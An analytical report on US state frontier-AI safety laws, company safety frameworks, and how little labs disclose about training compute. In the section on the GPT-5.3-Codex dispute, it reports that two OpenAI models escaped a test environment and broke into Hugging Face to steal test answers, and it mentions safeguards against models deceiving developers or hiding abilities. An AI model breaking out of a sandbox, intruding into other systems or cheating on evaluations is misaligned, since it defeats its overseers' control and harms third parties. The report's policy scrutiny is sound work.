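Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The Senate passed it 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that its definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the California and New York laws, so it too applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

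The public documents, a framework and transparency reports, are also much the same, according to LegiScan's summary. Large developers must also file disclosure statements and pay fees, as in New York, but the summary does not mention a public list. It includes new exemptions from the state's Freedom of Information Act but no duty to publish training compute or any other training-scale figure.

The Illinois law differs mainly in requiring audits. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party each year to check their compliance. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53 before passing it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents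 the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification.

None of the analyses describes the audit as a check on training compute. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an audit of the developer's compliance, which an auditor could interpret narrowly or broadly. Suppose a company has released five models and published transparency reports for three. An auditor checking whether the company had met all its duties would ask why the other two had no reports, and the company might answer that training them took 7×10^25 and 9×10^25 operations. The auditor could then check those counts against the company's records of chip use. An auditor who checked only whether the company had followed its framework might never ask about those two models.

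Only companies that consider themselves large frontier developers will hire an auditor, so even a thorough audit would miss the most serious error, which is a company wrongly concluding that it isn't covered. If a company makes that mistake by counting its largest model at 9×10^25 operations, no auditor will examine the count unless the attorney general first looks into the company.

The public will see at least part of the results, because LegiScan's summary lists publication among the law's audit requirements. The summary doesn't specify whether developers must publish the whole report or only its conclusions. A published audit could confirm that a company followed its procedures without giving any of the numbers the auditor checked. It would still help outsiders if it named every model the auditor treated as a frontier model, because they would then know which of the company's models had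 passed 10^26 operations, information that New York's list will not include.

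## The published safety frameworks

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would meet SB 53's requirement to publish a frontier AI framework, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of companies' safety practices, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

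OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks contain no training-scale figures, not even the 10^26 threshold. Meta has a rule that depends on growth in training compute but doesn't specify how much.

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI already had a voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, under which it rates its models' dangerous abilities and decides what safeguards they need. On 28 May 2026 it published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it described as focused on specific regulatory obligations (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI designates the new document as its frontier AI framework under California's law. The document also serves as its public summary of its safety practices under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

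OpenAI mentions compute once in the 20-page document, when it explains why it keeps both frameworks. It writes that the Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds like the FGF", the new framework. Compute thresholds therefore help decide which models the FGF covers, but OpenAI doesn't say what they are. It defines the covered models as frontier models under the California law and "general-purpose models with systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. Readers have to look up the California law to find its threshold of 10^26.

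The framework serves both laws, so it can cover a model that hasn't passed 10^26 operations. A model trained with 3×10^25, above the EU's threshold but below California's, could be covered for the EU's purposes only, while one trained with 3×10^26 would be covered for both. OpenAI doesn't list the models in either group. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, so it wouldn't reveal a larger model still in training.

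Under Section 4, OpenAI records its risk assessments for individual models in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report in California's law, and publishes details in system cards. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think its basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Its examples of such grounds are further training that materially changes the model's abilities, riskier uses of the model, and a serious incident.

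OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed.

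None of these triggers depends on how much compute OpenAI has added. Suppose it trains a model with 2×10^26 operations and later uses another 10^26 for reinforcement learning. Total compute rises by 50%, but OpenAI doesn't have to update the report unless the model's abilities or risks have materially changed. A much smaller round of 10^24 operations would require an update if it gave the model a dangerous new skill. This is a reasonable way to manage risk, since compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but readers can't tell from an updated report how much extra training took place.

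### Meta's compute rule

Meta released version 2 of its framework on 8 April 2026, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta publishes a "preparedness report", similar to a transparency report, when it releases a frontier model that it has trained from scratch. It also publishes one for an update to a released model if the update involves a "substantial increase in computing resources" over the cumulative total for the last version that had a report. An update can also qualify if the model crosses a risk threshold, or if new tools or kinds of input make it materially more capable in dangerous areas.

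Meta's rule is to compare each update with the last version that had a report, rather than with the previous version, so a series of small updates can eventually require a new report. Suppose Meta publishes a report on a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, then releases five updates that each add 2×10^25. No update adds more than 10% to the version just before it, but by the fifth the total is 3×10^26, 50% more than the version with the report.

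The rule gives no number for "substantial", so Meta could count a 20% increase as substantial or wait for the total to double, and outsiders can't use the rule to estimate compute. If Meta set the figure at 50% and cited the rule when it published a report, anyone who knew the earlier model took 2×10^26 operations could conclude that the new one took at least 3×10^26.

Meta also considers compute when it plans a model. It compares the new model's expected compute, abilities and intended uses with those of existing models, including other companies', and picks a "reference class" of comparable ones. Its preparedness reports are supposed to include evaluation results for that class. The comparison models might give readers only a weak hint about the new model's scale, since Meta could have picked them for their abilities or intended uses.

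### xAI's shrinking list of numbers

xAI's framework of 31 December 2025 was closely tied to the California law. xAI (2025) wrote that the document complied with the law, covered catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and outlined quantitative thresholds. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 doesn't mention the California law and takes much of its terminology from the EU's code of practice. xAI (2026) applies it to "frontier AI models, such as Grok" without defining "frontier". The word could refer to the 10^26 threshold, the EU's 10^25 or xAI's own judgment.

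xAI commits to a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It may run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model, after a serious incident, when new uses materially increase the risk, or when its reasons for accepting the risk have changed. As with OpenAI, extra compute isn't on the list. The June framework refers to training compute only in its section on security, where xAI explains that competitors can use distillation to reproduce a model's abilities with far less computing than the original required. It gives no figure for either.

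The June version also lacks any numerical limit on what a model may do. An August 2025 version barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. A week after publishing that limit, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. In the June framework, xAI says that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but it doesn't define any tiers. OpenAI's May framework contains the same sentence but does define its tiers.

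The table covers the whole of OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks and the sections of Meta's on scope and governance.

| Framework and version | Names the models it covers | States 10^26 | Extra compute can trigger a new assessment or report | Training-scale figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | No | No, refers to the statute | No | None |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 (sections 1 and 2) | No | No | Yes, after a "substantial increase" | None |
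| xAI, June 2026 | Only "Grok" | No | No | None |

### Anthropic, Google and other developers

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has one document to comply with the law and another for its own policy. According to its announcement, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. The framework also sorts models into tiers by ability and describes how Anthropic protects their parameters and responds to incidents. The older Responsible Scaling Policy remains in place as a voluntary policy, which can go beyond the law or differ from it.

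Gallagher criticizes this arrangement because the compliance framework defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed commitments are in the policy that the law doesn't enforce. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped one of those commitments, a promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. A company could similarly promise in a voluntary policy to retest a model after every doubling of training compute, then withdraw the promise without changing its compliance framework.

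Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, the update added new capability levels and a stricter security standard for misuse risks, but still relied on the company's internal judgment with little outside accountability. Gallagher quotes a commitment in Google's framework to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", another trigger that depends on what the model can do.

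A dispute over that commitment shows where a published compute figure would help. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start.

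The higher score doesn't prove that, because a model can also do better by using more computation on each answer, without further training. If Google had published the cumulative training compute of both Gemini 3 Pro and the model behind Deep Think, identical totals would have supported its account, and a higher total for Deep Think would have shown further training.

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have frameworks as well. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists twelve published frameworks, including theirs and those of smaller developers such as Cohere and Naver. The list doesn't show which of these companies have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

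### Disagreement about which models are covered

Because companies rarely name the models their frameworks cover, even specialists disagree about how many there are. The Brookings explainer *What is California’s AI safety law* puts the number at zero and describes the threshold as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Yet it counts five to eight companies, including Microsoft, as subject to the law, which would be possible only if each had at least begun a run much larger than those. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* says the thresholds capture three models from developers such as OpenAI and xAI.

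The Brookings figure is very hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of about 5×10^26 operations for Grok 4. If the threshold were even two orders of magnitude above the largest runs, those runs would have used about 10^24 operations, and Epoch AI's estimate would be 500 times too high, far beyond its widest margin of error. Companies could settle the question by listing the models they treat as frontier models under the law, without publishing any compute totals.

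### Why the numbers describe harm

The most prominent numbers in OpenAI's framework are 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which come from the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The rest are mostly deadlines, such as publishing changes to the framework within 30 days and reviewing it at least once every 12 months.

OpenAI also numbers its risk tiers from 1 to 3, but defines them in words. A model reaches Tier 2 for cyberattacks if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches Tier 2 if it helps a novice make a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 could. The loss-of-control tiers depend on how long a model can work on its own and how well it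 can hide what it is doing.

The law largely explains this choice, because it requires capability thresholds and supplies the harm figures. A company can repeat the law's definition of harm without revealing anything to competitors. Compute is harder to include, because a training total applies to a single model, while a framework covers many, including models the company hasn't built yet. The total would fit more naturally in a transparency report, which describes one model.

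A framework could still include a ratio. Meta's compute rule, for example, could replace "substantial" with a percentage, which would make the rule easier to check without disclosing the size of any model. The harm figures don't indicate training scale, since the limit of 50 deaths is the same for a model trained with 1.1×10^26 operations and one trained with 10^28.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

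In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case could become the first test of the law. OpenAI hadn't yet published its Frontier Governance Framework, so the accusation relied on the Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project based its argument on SB 53 and two OpenAI documents. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised safeguards for models with "High" cybersecurity ability, to protect against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or hiding its abilities. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that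 level. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which examined the model's activity only after the fact, would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against these risks. The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had released the model without the protections it had promised.

OpenAI replied that the Preparedness Framework did not require those protections in this case. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

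Even by OpenAI's account, the evidence about autonomy was mixed. The company admitted it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in these results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. However, the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, the security firm Irregular's test of how well a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks.

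The argument resumed in July 2026 after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's February defense no longer worked (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…*). Other critics thought the models had reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about that level and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

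By July, however, OpenAI had named the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that satisfies SB 53. The framework's Tier 3 for cyberattacks closely matches the definition of Critical, but the framework contains no promise to halt development at that tier. OpenAI commits instead to withholding a model from release if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. Anyone who alleged a breach of SB 53 would probably have to rely on that looser commitment.

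None of the critics cited a compute figure in February or July, because they could compare OpenAI's promises with its own account of what it had done. They did assume that GPT-5.3-Codex was a frontier model, which OpenAI did not dispute in the replies Nolan reported. If OpenAI had answered that training took only 8×10^25 operations, the case would have depended on a number that outsiders could only estimate.

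## Transparency reports for closed models

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it published a system card with about one page on training, which gives no figure for training scale. Anthropic describes the training of its Claude models in similarly general terms. For both companies' leading models, the only number about training that outsiders can find is the date on which the training data ends.

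The check covered nine facts about each model: training compute, a statement that compute is above or below 10^26 operations, parameters, training tokens, chips, training time, cost, energy, and the data cutoff date. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish any of these, so omitting one doesn't break the law, unlike omitting a required item such as the release date or (for a large developer) a summary of its risk assessments. The check covers Anthropic and OpenAI, and its results don't extend to the 2026 cards from Google, Meta and xAI.

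### What OpenAI says about training GPT-6 Astra

The training section in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three short paragraphs. OpenAI writes that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It then explains that it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to work through a problem before they answer. It ends with a caution about the test scores of older models.

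OpenAI used to publish much more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder et al., 2020) described GPT-3, which was also a closed model. The table compares that paper with the training section for GPT-6 Astra.

| Fact | GPT-3, 2020 paper | GPT-6 Astra, training section of the 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.14×10^23 FLOP | Absent |
| Above or below 10^26 | Below, from the figure above | Absent |
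| Parameters | 175 billion | Absent |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | Absent |
| Chips | Type only (Nvidia V100) | Absent |
| Training time | Absent | Absent |
| Training cost | Absent | Absent |
| Training energy | Absent | Absent |
| Data cutoff | Main web data runs to 2019 | Absent |

A reader can check OpenAI's arithmetic for GPT-3 but not for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-3, six operations per parameter per token, multiplied by 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, is 3.15×10^23 operations, almost exactly the published total.

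OpenAI stopped publishing these figures long before any state regulated frontier AI. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models." The competitive reason is easy to understand, but the safety reason is weaker for a single total such as training compute, which would show a rival how much OpenAI had spent on training but not how to build the model.

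### Hints in the rest of the card

OpenAI credits some of GPT-6 Astra's better behavior to changes in "the composition of our pre-training data", so it must have done at least some new pre-training instead of only refining an older model. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, refers to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The bet on pre-training could be a much larger run, but it could equally be a new method or a different mix of data.

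The card often compares GPT-6 Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparisons in its safety overview concern behavior. For example, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that monitoring the new model for misaligned behavior has a "significant compute cost", but this compute is used to run the model and its monitors after release, so it doesn't count toward training compute.

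OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to resist malicious instructions written by an automated attacker, GPT-Red. As with other synthetic data, the operations used to generate these instructions may or may not count toward the new model's total. OpenAI doesn't say how many there were.

OpenAI says its comparison scores for older models may come from versions updated after launch, so it evidently keeps changing some models after release. If those changes involve further training, they could add to the law's running compute total. A compute figure from launch day could then be out of date a few months later, and OpenAI might not have to publish a new report.

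OpenAI gives far more detail on the subjects that SB 53 does cover. It spends about 28 pages of the PDF edition on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. It also reports tests by outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

The card's timing also fits the law. GPT-6 Astra went first to customers in a program called Daybreak, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and OpenAI published the card the same day. That limited release already counted as deployment under SB 53, unless the customers had access mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

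### Cards that cover several models

A compulsory transparency report shows that a model took more than 10^26 operations to train. But OpenAI often describes several models in one card, which makes it harder to tell which of them passed that threshold. Its GPT-5.6 card covers Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest to run. OpenAI treats all three as having "High" ability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. That classification depends on what the models can do, so it doesn't show whether all three, only Sol, or none passed the legal threshold.

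OpenAI added the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the GPT-6 Astra card in an appendix on 22 September. A week later it added an appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says dots use existing models, so they don't seem to involve a new training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also covers multiple models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

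Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls them "the same underlying model". They share one training total, so anyone counting models above 10^26 from a list of product names would count this one twice.

Anthropic has given a stronger hint that the law applies to its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 cites the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53. This suggests that Anthropic treats the model as a frontier model, which would put its training compute above 10^26, though a company can also apply its compliance framework to a smaller model. In the safety overview of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework, which doesn't depend on compute thresholds.

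### What Anthropic says about training Claude

In the training section of its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says it used "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet", together with public and private datasets and synthetic data. The word "proprietary" signals that Anthropic regards the mix as a trade secret. The description doesn't give the amount of synthetic data. If it was a large share, counting the operations used to generate it could raise the training total considerably.

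*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of both Anthropic products as undisclosed.

The card for version 5.2 came out in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review by a blogger who has covered many system cards, found no meaningful differences between the card's training section and earlier ones. Mowshowitz says he concentrates on what is new in each card, so his review is good evidence that Anthropic didn't add a first published figure for Claude's training compute. However, he doesn't go through the nine facts one by one.

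Anthropic does publish many figures about what the model can do. Mowshowitz quotes an exercise where expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. He complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear how high this estimate would have to be to trigger its next safety threshold. Outsiders therefore can't always use the card's figures to check the company's decisions.

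### Cutoff dates

Anthropic lists the cutoff dates of its models up to Fable 5 on a help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. For the newer models, the dates come from third parties. CometAPI, which resells access to AI models, gives the date for GPT-6 Astra on an Arabic-language product page, *نظرة سريعة على GPT-6 Astra*. The software directory TrustList gives the other two in *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026).

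| Model | Release | Data cutoff | Days from cutoff to release | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | 129 to 159 | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 126 | $10 / $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | June 2026 | 132 to 161 | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 183 | $8 / $40 |

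Developers publish knowledge cutoff dates so that users know which events a model's training data may not cover. Readers can also use them to infer a little about training time. If OpenAI collected all its data for GPT-6 Astra before it began training, the whole run, including reinforcement learning, had to fit into the 126 days between the cutoff and the release. The actual limit would be shorter, because OpenAI also needed time for safety tests.

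Converting that limit into compute requires knowing the number of chips. The 100,000-chip cluster from the first section, running at 30% of its peak speed, would perform about 3.3×10^26 operations in 126 days. A cluster five times as large would perform 1.6×10^27. About 31,000 chips would pass 10^26 in that time.

Even the time limit may be wrong. A developer can start training on older data and add newer material later, so the run could have begun long before the cutoff. Some developers also give the date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable, which can be earlier than the end of its training data.

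Changes in the cutoff date between versions are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but its cutoff is only 18 days later. OpenAI might have trained the existing model further or started a new one on nearly the same data, and the two would have different compute totals under SB 53. Suppose GPT-6 Astra took 6×10^26 operations. Adding 10^26 would bring the new version's total to 7×10^26, while a new model trained from scratch might total only 4×10^26.

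A shared cutoff doesn't prove that two models share a training run either. Anthropic gives a January 2026 cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5's card describes it as a new model.

### Price and speed

Price and speed alone are a poor guide to a model's size, although a model that uses more parameters for each token needs more operations to produce it. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 generates text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and charges 20% less for it. A smaller model would explain both changes, but so would better chips or more efficient software. Anthropic also sells a fast mode that runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price.

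The prices in the table are also suspiciously similar. Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, and eight days after Anthropic cut its price to $8 and $40, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price. Competition is a more likely explanation than two companies building models of the same size and then shrinking them by the same amount within days of each other.

### Before and after the law

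OpenAI's description of its training data has become shorter since SB 53 took effect. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* for GPT-5.2, published three weeks earlier on 11 December 2025, named three kinds of data: public information from the internet, information from partnerships with third parties, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate." The training section for GPT-6 Astra, published nine months after that card, keeps only the phrase "diverse datasets."

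SB 53 probably didn't cause the change, because it doesn't cover training data. AB 2013, the separate law on training-data documentation, might have contributed, since developers may see less reason to repeat that information in a system card. Or OpenAI may simply have shortened a standard paragraph.

Anthropic's wording has changed less. Its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also described a proprietary mix, including public information from the internet "as of March 2025", data from third parties, contractors and users who had agreed to share it, and data that Anthropic generated itself. The card had a short passage on the company's carbon footprint but gave no energy figure, training compute or parameter count for either model.

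Neither company has published a new training-scale figure since the law took effect. Both do publish long risk assessments, as the law requires, but they were already doing so in 2025. A company that published little before 2026, such as xAI, would be a better test of the law's influence.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index provides a baseline from just before the law took effect and includes the companies that the check above leaves out. Wan and colleagues gave one point per question and counted information a company had made public anywhere, not only in system cards. The table shows total scores for six of the 13 companies.

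| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 |

These scores cover topics from data sources to a model's effects once people use it, so they don't measure disclosure about compute alone. OpenAI's score of 35 doesn't show which 35 questions it answered. The scores also changed between years partly because of new questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have continued the secrecy about training compute that Wan and colleagues found in what they have published since.

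IBM missed only five points, which shows that a company can answer nearly every question. More than five questions cover resources such as compute, energy and water, so IBM must have disclosed at least some of that information. IBM isn't competing to build the largest models and presumably has less to lose by describing how it trains them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, received middling scores. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because the companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to lead.

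## Open-weight models and smaller developers

Developers of open-weight models publish more about training scale than Anthropic and OpenAI do. Some of this information comes automatically with the download, and developers volunteer the rest. Very little of it is due to state law, because the models with the fullest published figures were trained with far too few operations for California's or New York's law to cover them.

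### What the files show

Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. That is about 2.8 trillion parameters, which matches the number Moonshot advertises.

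The parameter count can mislead when a developer compresses the files. Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026). Hugging Face, which hosts the files, lists 598 billion on Amazon's page for the model. The page's tags include MXFP4, a format that packs two parameters into each byte and adds one byte for every 32 parameters. Counting each byte as one parameter would give 550 billion plus 34 billion, or 584 billion, which is close to the listed number. Compression is therefore the likely explanation, and the larger figure describes the model.

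The files also show what share of a model's parameters is used for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo and Mistral Large 4 (from the French developer Mistral) are all mixture-of-experts models, which have most of their parameters divided into blocks called experts and use only a few blocks for any one token. Only the parameters in use, called active parameters, count in the first section's rule, 6 × parameters × training tokens.

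| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations per training token (6 × active) | Training tokens needed to pass 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 3.3×10^11 | About 300 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 2.9×10^11 | About 340 trillion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 6.2×10^11 | About 160 trillion |

The files of an open-weight model don't show how many tokens it was trained on, or the chips, training time, cost or energy used. Each developer decides whether to disclose those. Mistral writes that it trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centers. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, rounds this to 4,000 and says training took roughly two months. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo with benchmark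 scores, speed and cost per task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute" but doesn't give an amount.

The launch posts, model pages and press coverage checked for the three models gave no total for training compute, tokens or energy. The check did not cover the Kimi K3 technical report, where Moonshot had promised details of the model's training. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, gives the report's length as 47 pages. The check also did not cover Nvidia's cards for its Nemotron models, so it does not show whether any of them states cumulative training compute. Such a figure would be the closest public match to the running total that SB 53 uses.

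### Estimating the compute

An outsider can calculate the pre-training compute of an earlier Moonshot model from published figures. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion pre-training tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the total is about 3.0×10^24 operations, or about a thirty-fourth of the legal threshold.

Using total instead of active parameters can greatly overestimate training compute. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese research project, describes two models trained on the same 10.5 trillion tokens. One uses all of its 8.59 billion parameters for every token. The other has 32.14 billion parameters but activates only 3.83 billion per token, choosing 8 of 128 experts. Although the second model is almost four times as large, the rule gives 2.4×10^23 operations for it and 5.4×10^23 for the first.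 Using all 32.14 billion parameters would make the second model's estimate more than eight times as high.

When a developer publishes its chips but not its token count, the other method from the first section applies. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model backed by the Korean government. Its developers planned for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips and sized the model to the number of operations that allowed. B200 chips belong to the same Blackwell generation as Mistral's. If each chip has a peak of 2.5×10^15 operations per second, two and a half times the H100's, and runs at 30% of that peak, 70 days yield 2.3×10^24 operations. With 33 billion active parameters, that is enough for about 12 trillion tokens, which is close to the other token counts here and makes the assumptions look reasonable.

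| Model | Published figures | Estimated compute | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4, mixture of experts | 3.83 billion active parameters, 10.5 trillion tokens | 2.4×10^23 | 0.2% |
| LLM-jp-4, all parameters active | 8.59 billion parameters, 10.5 trillion tokens | 5.4×10^23 | 0.5% |
| A.X K2 | 512 chips, about 70 days | 2.3×10^24 | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0×10^24 | 3% |
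| Mistral Large 4 | 3,800 chips, about two months | 1.5×10^25 | 15% |

The estimate for Large 4 uses the same assumptions about the chips as the one for A.X K2, but the conclusion that Large 4 falls below the threshold hardly depends on them. To reach 10^26 operations in 60 days at 30% of peak, each of the 3,800 chips would need a peak speed of 1.7×10^16 operations per second, about 17 times the H100's. After the public preview opened on 6 October, Mistral did three more weeks of reinforcement learning before releasing the weights. If all 3,800 chips had worked on that without a break, they would have added about 5×10^24 operations and brought the total to 2×10^25, a fifth of the threshold.

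It is harder to tell whether Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the threshold. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, a year after K2. If Moonshot had increased its compute at the fivefold yearly pace that Epoch AI found for frontier models, pre-training K3 would have taken 1.5×10^25 operations, or about 24 trillion tokens. Reaching the threshold would have taken about 160 trillion tokens, ten times what K2 used.

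Reinforcement learning is the main reason to doubt that K3.1 Pro is below the 10^26-operation threshold. *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, confirms that Moonshot did no new pre-training and put the extra compute into later stages. In reinforcement learning, the model generates an answer, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and then trains on it, which takes about six. With 104 billion active parameters, the total is about 8.3×10^11 operations per token. To get from 1.5×10^25 to 10^26 operations, Moonshot would have had to generate and train on about 100 trillion tokens. That is a huge number, so the model is probably below the threshold, but Moonshot's wording doesn't rule out that it is above.

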